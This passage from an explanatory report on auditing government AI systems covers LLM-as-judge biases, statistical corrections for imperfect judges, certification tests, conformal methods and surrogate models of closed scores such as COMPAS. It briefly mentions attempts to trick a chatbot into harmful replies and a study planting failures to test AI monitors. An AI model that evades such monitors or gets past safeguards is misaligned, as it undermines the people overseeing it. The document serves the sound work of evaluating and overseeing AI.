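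The 90% is the chatbot's accuracy. Government Digital Service gives no error rate for the judge, whose mistakes could change that figure a lot. If a judge passed every good answer and half of the bad ones, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 80% would score 90%. The team did check a fair amount by hand, including 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the 23,838 questions in the first pilot. Publishing how often the judge and the experts agreed on such a sample would make the 90% much easier to interpret.

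The service also reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 recorded attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful or inappropriate replies. This is encouraging, but the count would not include any attempt that nobody recognised.

A language model used as a judge can give an answer a perfect score without confirming any of its claims. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025), a publicly reviewed code change by a GOV.UK Chat developer, adds a test of whether answers agree with their sources. The judge lists the facts in the sources and the claims in the answer, then marks each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" ("I don't know"). Only a "no" lowers the score, so an invented claim passes unless the sources contradict it.

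The developer posted an example of the chatbot answering a question about passports. Because of a bug, the judge received no sources, so it marked the claims "idk". It still gave the answer a perfect 1.0, explaining that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context". After the code had been merged, a colleague found that the program was looking for the sources in a database where it had never saved them. The bug was in a command for testing individual questions, and the review contains no sign that it affected the pilots. A test answer with a deliberate error would have exposed the bug by also scoring 1.0.

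### A smaller filter in Singapore

A live check can use a small classifier instead of a large language model. LionGuard 2, the Singaporean filter, uses an OpenAI model to convert text into a list of numbers, from which a very small neural network estimates whether the text is unsafe. The filter can screen users' questions and a chatbot's replies. Retraining the network takes less than two minutes. The government uses the filter across its internal systems.

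Large language models still influenced the filter's judgements, because three of them, chosen from six for their agreement with human annotators, labelled the data. Results on the filter's own test set therefore partly measure how well it reproduces the three models' labels.

The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

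On a scale from 0 to 100, the filter scored 77.0 on its own test set. On a separate benchmark, it scored 88.1 for Singlish, the local mixture of English and other languages, but only 66.6 for Tamil. A score of about 67 could mean that the filter catches every harmful text but half of its flags are false alarms, or that it raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful texts. These two problems need different remedies, so an agency should ask for precision and recall separately. On the same Tamil texts, Google's commercial filter scored 73.4 and OpenAI's scored 7.4, so a filter's reputation in English is a poor guide to its performance in another language.

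GovTech, the Singaporean agency behind the filter, advises software teams to vary their response with the risk score. An application might log texts with low scores, warn the user about those with medium scores and block those with high scores. GovTech also recommends stacking several filters so that one can catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the filters miss different things.

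### Looking for planted faults

A language model can also run most of an audit itself, choosing questions, reading the replies and following up on anything suspicious. Researchers measure how well this works by planting a fault and counting how often the model finds it. Apollo Research (2026) tested AI monitors by inserting failures into real sessions of an AI system writing software. The monitors rated how serious each failure was, and the researchers measured how well the ratings ranked the sessions and how far off each rating was.

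Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) report a detection rate for a simpler version of the task in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They took pairs of answers to the same question and made one answer in each pair wrong. In some pairs, they also added citations to the wrong answer to make it look better supported. Three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, judged the pairs. Even under stricter instructions to ignore citations, the models picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time.

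This is close to a best case for an auditor. The judges could compare the faulty answer with a correct one, which isn't available in a live check. They were also given the faulty answer, whereas a live audit has to find it first. If the benefits chatbot gives wrong deadlines only to self-employed claimants, a model-run audit can detect the error only if its test questions cover self-employment.

### Faults in the judges

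Judges are less reliable when both answers are acceptable. Zhao and colleagues also gave them pairs of answers with the same substance, one of which had extra citations or source labels, so the right verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the citations 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the whole effect. This matters for government chatbots, which often link to their sources. A judge comparing two versions of a chatbot might favour the one with more links even if they add nothing.

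Length can also sway a judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of equally good answers, one of them lengthened with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. The model chose the lengthened answer every time, although it marked down obvious padding. Across 15 judges, this preference was strongest in cheap models and close to zero in several leading ones.

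A long answer can be worse for the person who has to use it. The Open Data Institute found that some chatbots buried accurate answers to citizens' questions in unrelated information. Making the answers more concise reduced their accuracy, so an agency can't assume that shorter answers will stay accurate. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) describes automated scores that often failed good answers, apparently because they differed in length from the reference answers.

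The order of the answers also matters. The preferences that Xu and colleagues estimated imply that, given two equally good answers, DeepSeek-chat would choose the second about 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first about 80% of the time. The Claude figure comes from a single set of 30 answers. Both models did well at picking the best answers in a set, where quality differed more, so order may matter most when answers are similar in quality.

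A language model used as a judge may also favour its own outputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies that found this bias, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Panickssery and colleagues. An agency could avoid this bias by using a different model as the judge, but that model may still make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

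### When two models share their errors

Goel and colleagues measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a chatbot and a judge each answer 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 810 questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 3, so the expected agreement is 0.813. Suppose they actually choose the same wrong option on 60 questions and make their other errors on different questions. Both are then right on 860, so the observed agreement is 0.92, and CAPA is about 0.57. A CAPA of 0 would mean that they agreed no more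 often than two independent models with the same accuracy.

If this judge graded the chatbot by its own knowledge, it would mark 60 of the chatbot's 100 wrong answers as correct. An equally accurate judge whose errors were unrelated to the chatbot's would mark about 3 as correct. When models give a probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities to calculate how often the two models would agree, so it also captures differences in confidence.

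Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade 39 models on 8,707 questions without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Because more accurate models also deserve higher scores, the researchers controlled for accuracy, which reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, but the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% compared with 41%.

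An agency that buys its chatbot and its judge from one supplier should therefore check how many errors they share. The judge may pass the chatbot's mistakes, and if the agency also uses it to compare bids, it may favour that supplier's product over a better one. The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and it measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from a conversation about benefits. The judges were open models that are now old, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. But the pattern held for every judge tested, and checking for shared errors takes little extra work if the agency already has human grades.

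GOV.UK Chat illustrates both arrangements. The official record from 2025 lists Claude Sonnet 4 as its only large language model, so the live check apparently ran on the same model that wrote the answers. That may be acceptable for checks on tone but is riskier for checks on facts. For tests before launch, the documentation for *govuk-chat-evaluation* mentions judges from Amazon's Nova family, and the code review used one of OpenAI's open models. The team could therefore test Claude's answers with models from two other developers.

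### How far the remedies go

Using a judge from another developer removes the judge's preference for its own output, but the judge may still share errors with the model it grades. Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and, within each group, compared only pairs from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, an agency that upgrades both its chatbot and its judge may reduce the errors each makes but increase the proportion they share. The agency should therefore compare candidate judges on questions that its own chatbot has answered wrongly.

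A narrower rubric can remove some biases, but it can also make a judge miss differences between answers. Zhao and colleagues gave their judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. The judges stopped rewarding citations, but they also began to rate answers as equal when people could tell them apart, such as when one left out a step in the reasoning. In the benefits example, a judge told to consider only whether an answer is correct might give the same rating to a reply with the deadline and one without it.

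A two-step process worked better. A model first removed the citations and source labels while keeping the substance. The judge then compared the cleaned-up answers and picked the better one in 96.5% to 100% of cases where the difference was real but moderate. This takes two model calls instead of one, so it is more practical before launch than while a member of the public is waiting.

The third remedy is to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Xu and colleagues showed in July 2026 that for some biases this is impossible from the judge's comparisons alone. The usual statistical model for comparing answers A and B, with A shown first, is:

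log-odds of preferring A = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B) + k

Elaboration is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a plain one, c is how much the judge favors elaboration, and k is how much it favors whichever answer comes first. The agency can estimate k by showing the same pairs in both orders. This doesn't work for c, because the model predicts exactly the same verdicts if the agency adds 1 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtracts 1 from c. Elaborated answers may win because the judge favors elaboration or because they are better, and the comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real judges, finding that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

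Software that claims to remove such a bias therefore relies on an assumption, usually that elaboration is unrelated to quality. When Xu and colleagues designed a test in which this assumption held, correction helped five cheap judges find more of the five best answers in each set, an increase of 20 to 32 percentage points. On a collection of summaries where people preferred the longer ones, the same correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

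The agency can get the missing information by writing each answer twice, once plainly and once with elaboration that adds nothing. The two versions have the same quality, so any consistent preference between them, after allowing for the order in which they are shown, must come from the judge. Alternatively, the agency can have people compare a few pairs of answers, and switch the correction on only if the judge agrees with them at least as closely with it as without it. With 40 trusted comparisons, this rule switched the correction on in 59% of the trials where elaboration was irrelevant to quality, and in none where it was a real sign of quality. A stronger model could also make these comparisons, but it might share the bias the agency is trying to remove.

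## What a meta-model's result allows an auditor to claim

An auditor has to turn test results into statements that other people will rely on. At the benefits agency, the auditor might write that the error predictor caught 80% of the errors in a test, that the benefits model is wrong on fewer than 6% of claims, or that the model is safe to use.

The statement about the test needs only correct labels for claims that the predictor was not trained on. The statement about the benefits model's error rate also needs a sample that represents the claims in question, and allowances for chance and for the meta-model's own mistakes. Improving the meta-model does not remove these requirements. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on LLM judges that decline to answer when unsure, notes that better calibration or ranking does not guarantee any particular error rate among the verdicts a judge gives. To call the benefits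 model safe, the auditor must also know how much harm its errors do and how much harm is acceptable.

### How many errors the predictor missed

Suppose that in normal use, caseworkers review the 13,500 flagged claims and find 4,000 errors. They also make fresh decisions on a random 600 of the 86,500 unflagged claims, which takes 200 hours, and find 7 errors. At that rate, the unflagged claims would contain about 1,000 errors, giving a recall of about 80%.

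A different 600 claims might have contained 4 errors or 12. The auditor can allow for this with a Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the error rate u at which a sample of 600 would contain 7 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(600, k) × u^k × (1 − u)^(600 − k), for k from 0 to 7, = 0.025

The lower limit is the rate at which 7 or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of audits.

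| | Fewest misses | Best estimate | Most misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among unflagged claims | 0.47% | 1.17% | 2.39% |
| Missed errors | about 400 | about 1,000 | about 2,100 |
| Recall | 91% | 80% | 66% |
| Error rate of the benefits model | 4.4% | 5.0% | 6.1% |

The auditor can say, with 95% confidence, that the benefits model was wrong on between 4.4% and 6.1% of that year's claims. The best estimate is 5%, but the evidence does not show that the rate is below 6%.

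Narrowing the range takes a lot of caseworkers' time. If they reviewed 2,400 unflagged claims and found 28 errors, the estimate would be the same and the range for recall would shrink to between 73% and 86%, but the reviews would take 800 hours. If they reviewed 600 and found no errors, the upper limit on missed errors would still be about 530.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Caseworkers can check every claim that the error predictor flags, but the agency's chatbot may produce too many flagged answers for that. Suppose an LLM judge grades 20,000 of the chatbot's answers and flags 8% as faulty. In earlier tests, the judge had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 4%. The flagged answers are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

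flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.85 − 0.04) ≈ 4.9%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate a condition's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. Without the correction, this judge's flagged rate is too high if fewer than about 21% of the answers are faulty, and too low if more are.

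The agency only has estimates of the judge's recall and false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were really 3%, the corrected figure would be 6.1%, and if it were 5%, the figure would be 3.8%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Stated for the share of faulty answers, it is approximately:

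standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + r²R(1 − R)/a + (1 − r)²F(1 − F)/b] / (R − F)

Here f is the share of the n judged answers that were flagged, r is the corrected rate, R is the judge's recall and F is its false-positive rate. People measured R on faulty answers (a of them) and F on sound ones (b of them). The 95% interval is r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose staff graded 100 faulty answers and 400 sound ones before launch to measure the judge's error rates. If the agency treats those rates as exact, the interval for the chatbot's true fault rate is 4.5% to 5.4%. If it includes their uncertainty, the interval widens to 2.6% to 7.3%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which applies to the 95% of answers that are sound. Grading more sound answers by hand would therefore narrow the interval, while running the judge on another 20,000 answers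 would hardly change it.

Many published evaluations leave this uncertainty out. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on a judge's raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The standard error also grows as the gap between recall and the false-positive rate shrinks, because the formula divides by that gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correction can then make a result worse, especially if the auditor uses one set of judge error rates for two systems. The paper compares two small language models on biology questions, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero.

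The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Measuring its error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. An agency comparing two vendors' chatbots should therefore measure the judge's errors on each. If the judge is this weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

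An agency can get a more stable estimate if it accepts a little bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the fault rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels.

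### Certifying that faults are below a limit

An agency may only need to know whether the fault rate is below a limit in a contract or policy. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It starts by assuming that the system is at or above the limit, and certifies the system only if the evidence against that assumption is strong:

1. People label a small random sample of answers, and the judge labels the same ones. This gives estimates of the judge's recall and false-positive rate.
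2. The auditor calculates what share of answers the judge would flag if the true fault rate were exactly at the limit.
3. The auditor subtracts a margin for chance, which includes the uncertainty about the judge.
4. The judge labels a much larger random sample. The system passes if the flagged share is below the resulting threshold.

If the limit is L, the threshold is:

threshold = T − 1.645 × √[T(1 − T)/n + L²R(1 − R)/a + (1 − L)²F(1 − F)/b], where T = F + (R − F) × L

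The other letters mean the same as before, and 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly passing a system at about 5%. In the chatbot example, a limit of 10% gives a T of 12.1% and a threshold of 10.5%. The judge flagged 8%, so the chatbot passes. With a limit of 6%, the threshold is 7.3% and the chatbot fails, even though its estimated fault rate is 4.9%.

If the agency knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold for the 6% limit would be 8.5%, and the same chatbot would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". A vendor might reasonably complain that its product failed because the agency had graded too few answers by hand.

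The test assumes that both samples are independent random draws from the same population of answers. The chatbot example does not fully meet this assumption, because staff assembled the 100 faulty and 400 sound answers before launch. The result holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on live answers as on those 500. The agency must also choose the judge using other data. If it tries ten judges on the labelled sample and keeps the one that scores best, it will probably overestimate that judge's accuracy.

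Feng and colleagues describe the 5% risk as strictly controlled, but their theorem includes a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. They say the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the labelled sample is tiny, and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits for those cases. Failures are often rare in government work, so an auditor should treat the 5% as approximate.

### Using a few human labels to correct many automated ones

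Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. It does not model the judge's two error rates, and instead measures how far the judge's overall result is from the human one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few laboratory measurements. For a fault rate, the estimate is:

estimate = judge's flagged rate on all answers − (judge's flagged rate − human fault rate) on the graded sample

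Suppose staff grade 500 random live answers and find 25 faulty, or 5%. The judge flags 40 of the same 500, or 8%, of which 21 are real faults and 19 are false alarms. The judge's rate is 3 points too high on this sample. It also flagged 8% of all 20,000 answers, so the agency subtracts 3 points and estimates that 5% are faulty.

This calculation does not narrow the range much. The judge and the staff disagree on 23 of the 500 answers, so the estimate of the judge's error is almost as uncertain as an estimate made directly from the 25 faults. With a worse judge, the range would be wider than if the agency had ignored the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's verdicts by how useful they are. In this example the best weight is about a half.

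| Method | Answers graded by people | Estimated fault rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the judge's error rates treated as exact | 100 faulty and 400 sound, before launch | 4.9% | 4.5% to 5.4% |
| Correction including uncertainty about the judge | The same 500 | 4.9% | 2.6% to 7.3% |
| Human grades only | 500 random live answers | 5.0% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The same 500 live answers | 5.0% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
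| PPI++ | The same 500 live answers | 5.0% | 3.5% to 6.5% |

An auditor should not use the narrowest interval, because it ignores what the agency doesn't know about the judge. When the same correction accounts for that uncertainty, the interval is wider than the one from 500 human grades with no judge. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, would have beaten human grading alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

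Prediction-powered inference works even with an inaccurate judge, but the graded answers must come from the same population as the rest, and the judge must not have been trained on them. The 500 answers from before launch fail the first condition, because a fifth of them are faulty. The judge would flag 101 of them and 100 are faulty, so the method would subtract only 0.2 points and report a fault rate of 7.8%. The correction based on recall and the false-positive rate still works on such a sample if the judge's error rates are the same on live answers. The agency can avoid relying on that assumption if it can draw a random sample of live answers.

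The agency should also decide in advance how many human grades to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this. According to the paper, treating a model's predictions as true labels leads to samples that are too small.

### Clearing individual cases

Conformal methods help an agency decide which individual cases it can leave unreviewed by comparing each new case with past cases that have known answers. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses this approach to select outputs, most of which are correct. For example, it can select draft radiology reports that a hospital could use without rewriting.

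Suppose the benefits agency has 2,000 claims that caseworkers have already decided afresh, and that neither model learned from. The error predictor scores these reference claims and 1,000 new ones. For each new claim, the agency calculates:

p = (1 + number of wrongly decided reference claims that looked at least as safe) / (number of reference claims + 1)

If three wrongly decided reference claims were rated at least as safe as a new claim, p is 4/2,001, or about 0.2%. A low value means the predictor rarely rates a wrong decision as this safe.

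The agency then decides what share of the claims it clears may be wrong, say 1%. It sorts the new claims by p and finds the largest number k for which the k-th smallest value is no more than 1% × k/1,000. If k is 600, the cut-off is 0.6%, so the agency clears the 600 claims with the smallest p and caseworkers review the other 400. Over many batches, the share of cleared claims in each batch that are wrong will average at most 1%.

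The guarantee requires the new claims to be exchangeable with the reference claims, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any result. Random draws from the same population meet this condition. A change in the eligibility rules would violate it and would also invalidate the other guarantees here.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average. One batch may contain more errors, and the errors may fall mainly on one group. For example, the agency could clear 600 claims with 1% errors overall while wrongly refusing a much larger share of the self-employed parents among them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for every kind of case are generally impossible with limited data. A guarantee for a typical claim also does not automatically apply to the selected claims, so Gui and colleagues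 designed theirs for the selected set.

LLM judges can use similar methods. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a cheap model's judgment when that model is confident and passes other cases to stronger models. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second evaluation method on uncertain cases before declining to judge them. Its observed error rate was at or below the target in every configuration tested. However, the method needs the judge's internal scores, which an agency may not get from a commercial model.

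These guarantees cover only the verdicts that the judge gives. If the judge skips the difficult questions, and the chatbot does worst on those, the chatbot's fault rate on the judged questions will be lower than its fault rate overall.

Some guarantees cover even less. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes adding random noise to a judge's scores to limit the effect of measured biases, such as sensitivity to formatting. The guarantee applies only to one fixed batch of answers and the types of change tested. It does not establish that the scores are correct, so an auditor should ask any vendor that calls its judge "provably unbiased" which biases the guarantee covers.

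### The most that a judge can save

In the chatbot example, PPI++ gave about the same precision as 840 human grades would have given, although staff graded only 500. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do much better with this judge. Even with unlimited automated verdicts, the human sample can be worth at most this many times its real size:

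maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts. In the example, ρ² is about 0.41, so the maximum is 1.7.

Their main result applies to a judge that agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the system it grades is right. In that case ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the gain cannot exceed 2. An agency that would need 1,000 human grades without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge. The limit is higher for a better judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could at best cut the number of human grades to a quarter.

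Agreement between a judge and people, like accuracy, can be high even if the judge never flags anything, so high agreement alone is not a reason to expect more. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one system's accuracy by up to 10 points and understate another's by up to 10, so it could rank two systems in the wrong order even if their accuracy differed by nearly 20 points.

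The experiments found gains below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models tested are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models an agency uses.

The limit applies to random sampling and to tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. Checking whether an answer includes the 30-day deadline may be much easier than writing a complete answer, so a judge with the official guidance could save more reviews on that check. The limit is also about estimating a rate, so an error predictor that finds 4,000 wrong decisions is useful to the people affected even if it barely reduces the number of random reviews the agency needs.

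### When two checks miss the same errors

Agencies may try to strengthen a claim by adding a second check. If each check misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. If the misses are correlated, the share is higher:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The share of errors that two checks both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If m is 20% and ρ is 0.5, both checks miss 12% of errors. Of the benefits model's 5,000 errors, one check alone would miss 1,000, two uncorrelated checks would both miss 200, and two checks with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 600.

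The second check also adds false alarms. Suppose each check has a false-positive rate of 10%, the false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, and caseworkers review any claim that either check flags. The second check then catches 400 more errors and flags 4,275 more sound claims. Reviewing these takes about one extra caseworker. That may be worth paying for, but 400 is half the number of additional errors the agency would expect to catch if it assumed the checks were unrelated.

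Two checks that use language models are likely to miss some of the same errors, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. A vendor that multiplies two 20% miss rates and reports that both checks miss only 4% of errors has made the favourable assumption that the misses are independent. The auditor can instead measure the overlap by running both checks on errors that caseworkers found in a random sample. If each check misses 20 of 100 known errors and both miss 12, the 95% interval for the share missed by both is about 6% to 20%, which excludes the claimed 4%. The sample has to be random because errors found only in cases selected for review may not represent errors in the rest, a problem known as selective labels.

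### What a claim of safety adds

All these methods estimate how often a system disagrees with the people who labelled the sample. If caseworkers apply a rule wrongly, a system that copies them will pass. Feng and colleagues warn that statistical validity "should not be conflated with objective moral correctness", and advise against relying on a certificate in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

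A claim of safety also depends on how the errors affect people. After caseworkers correct the 4,000 errors they found, between about 400 and 2,100 remain. If a tenth of those are wrongful refusals that each lead to a family's eviction, the system causes between 40 and 210 evictions a year. A larger sample would narrow that range, but somebody would still have to decide whether that many evictions is acceptable.

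That decision depends partly on the alternative. If caseworkers would get 8% of claims wrong without the benefits model, an error rate of at most 6.1% is an improvement overall. The model might still be worse than caseworkers for self-employed parents under 25, for whom it is wrong 15% of the time.

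## What stays hidden when the monitored system is closed

A benefits agency can estimate how often a vendor's model is wrong by checking a random sample of its decisions, even without knowing how the model works. The agency usually needs more information to learn why the model does badly on a group such as self-employed parents under 25, or whether it has a fault that hasn't affected anyone yet. The vendor may refuse to provide that information, or may not have it.

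Getting access to a model is a different problem from understanding it. A vendor that only lets the agency submit claims and receive scores is withholding the model. But even an agency with a complete copy may find nobody, inside or outside the vendor, who can explain what the model's millions of learned numbers do. A better contract could get the agency the vendor's files, but it would not reveal a fault that the vendor doesn't know about.

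Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe supply chains in which one company trains a model, another adapts it and a regulated organisation uses it. That organisation may be unaware of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier that created it never noticed it, or because it arises only when several suppliers' products work together. At the benefits agency, one company's online form might leave the income field blank if a claimant types a comma, and another company's model might read the blank as zero. Each company would find nothing wrong when testing its own product.

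Asking a language model for its reasons does not solve this problem. It will give a plausible explanation, but, as Reed and colleagues note, that explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what an auditor can do with it. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output. White-box access covers the whole model: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling one input) and its gradients. It also lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code and the vendor's own test results. An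 auditor may have access to the model, to this material, or to both.

Many agencies have less than black-box access, because all they hold is paperwork or a log of past decisions. For the benefits model, the levels compare roughly as follows:

| What the auditor has | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A restricted purpose, or a test that the vendor never ran | Whether any decision is right |
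| Log of decisions | Error rates by group, once caseworkers supply the right answers | Faults on kinds of claim that nobody has made yet |
| Queries | Whether changing one detail of a claim changes the score | Most rare faults, and the reasons for a result |
| Probabilities | Close calls, and signs that a record was in the training data | How the model reached them |
| Internals | Inputs built to make the model fail, and traits it has inferred | Where the fault came from |
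| Training data and vendor's tests | Biased labels, missing groups and known weaknesses | How the finished model behaves |

Suppose the agency suspects that the model penalises people who have recently moved house. In the log, those people are also younger and earn less, so their lower scores may have another cause. With query access, the auditor can submit the same claim twice, changing only the address history. But queries show only the output of the whole system, not what each part contributed. If the agency's chatbot refuses to answer a question, for example, an auditor can't tell whether the language model or a separate filter was responsible.

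### Imitating a closed model

An auditor who has only a log can still build a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the closed system and that people can inspect. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did this for risk scores from policing, criminal justice and lending, without querying the closed systems. For each person, they needed the score, what the person went on to do, and some of the facts the score might have used.

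They trained two models on the same people. The surrogate learned to reproduce the score by minimising the average squared difference:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (closed system's score − surrogate's score)²

The other model, the outcome model, learned to predict what really happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both have a form that people can read, because they add up a separate contribution from each fact:

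prediction = constant + h₁(age) + h₂(number of prior offences) + …

The auditor can graph each trait's contribution to the risk score in both models and subtract one from the other. If the surrogate adds more risk for a trait than the outcome model does, the closed score may overstate that trait's risk.

The method worked in two cases where the answer was at least partly known. A published formula for New York police stops gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. The team used it to score about 126,000 stops, and the surrogate recovered those three point values and assigned zero to everything else. In Chicago, the police released 16 facts about each person and said that their score for involvement in shootings used only eight. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

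The best-known score they studied was COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the data from a Florida county through a public records request. The two models agreed about the effect of prior offences but not about race. Compared with the recorded outcomes, the surrogate overstated the risk for Black defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants. The outcomes may also reflect past discrimination against Black people. If that discrimination inflated Black defendants' recorded reoffending, the true difference in risk between Black and white defendants would be smaller than the recorded one.

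How much this reveals about COMPAS depends on the surrogate's *fidelity*, meaning how closely it reproduces the closed score. Tan and colleagues measured fidelity as the square root of the average squared difference between the two scores, which was about 2 points on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10. This is a loose imitation, since always guessing the middle of the scale would give an error of 2.9 points if the scores were spread evenly.

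More data would probably not have helped. Training on only 1,000 people raised the figure to 2.1, and adding 3,000 people to the full set lowered it to 1.98. More flexible models did no better. The more likely cause is that COMPAS uses facts missing from ProPublica's data, and the team devised a test for this. If a closed score relies on a useful fact that the auditor lacks, the surrogate and the outcome model should both make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores.

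The missing facts weaken the finding on race. If one of them is more common among Black defendants, its effect may appear in the surrogate as an effect of race, so the result does not show that COMPAS takes race as an input. The team deliberately included race in the surrogate because a score can disadvantage a group through related facts even when group membership is not an input.

### Close on average and wrong for a few

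Even a surrogate with excellent fidelity can miss what matters most. Suppose the benefits model scores claims from 0 to 100, and a surrogate matches it exactly on 99,900 of the year's claims but is 60 points too high on the other 100. Its fidelity is:

√(0.001 × 60²) ≈ 1.9 points

A surrogate that was off by 1.9 points on every claim would have the same fidelity but be much more accurate for those 100. They might be all the people with a foreign employer, whom the vendor's model nearly always refuses. A training sample of 20,000 claims would contain about 20 of theirs, and fitting so few would improve a simple model's overall fit very little.

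The COMPAS data had this problem with older defendants. The surrogate and the outcome model disagreed about people over 70, but only 0.5% of the sample, at most 35 of fewer than 7,000 people, were that old.

The agency should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group and look at the largest differences as well as the average. It can treat anything odd in the surrogate as a lead and, if it has query access, check it by submitting matching claims to the real model. The real model's responses are also better evidence in a dispute. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022), which is based mainly on French law, predicts that courts will give surrogates little weight. An input on which the real system broke a rule is much stronger evidence, provided the auditor had the right to use the data in it.

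### How rare a fault queries can find

If a fault appears in a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

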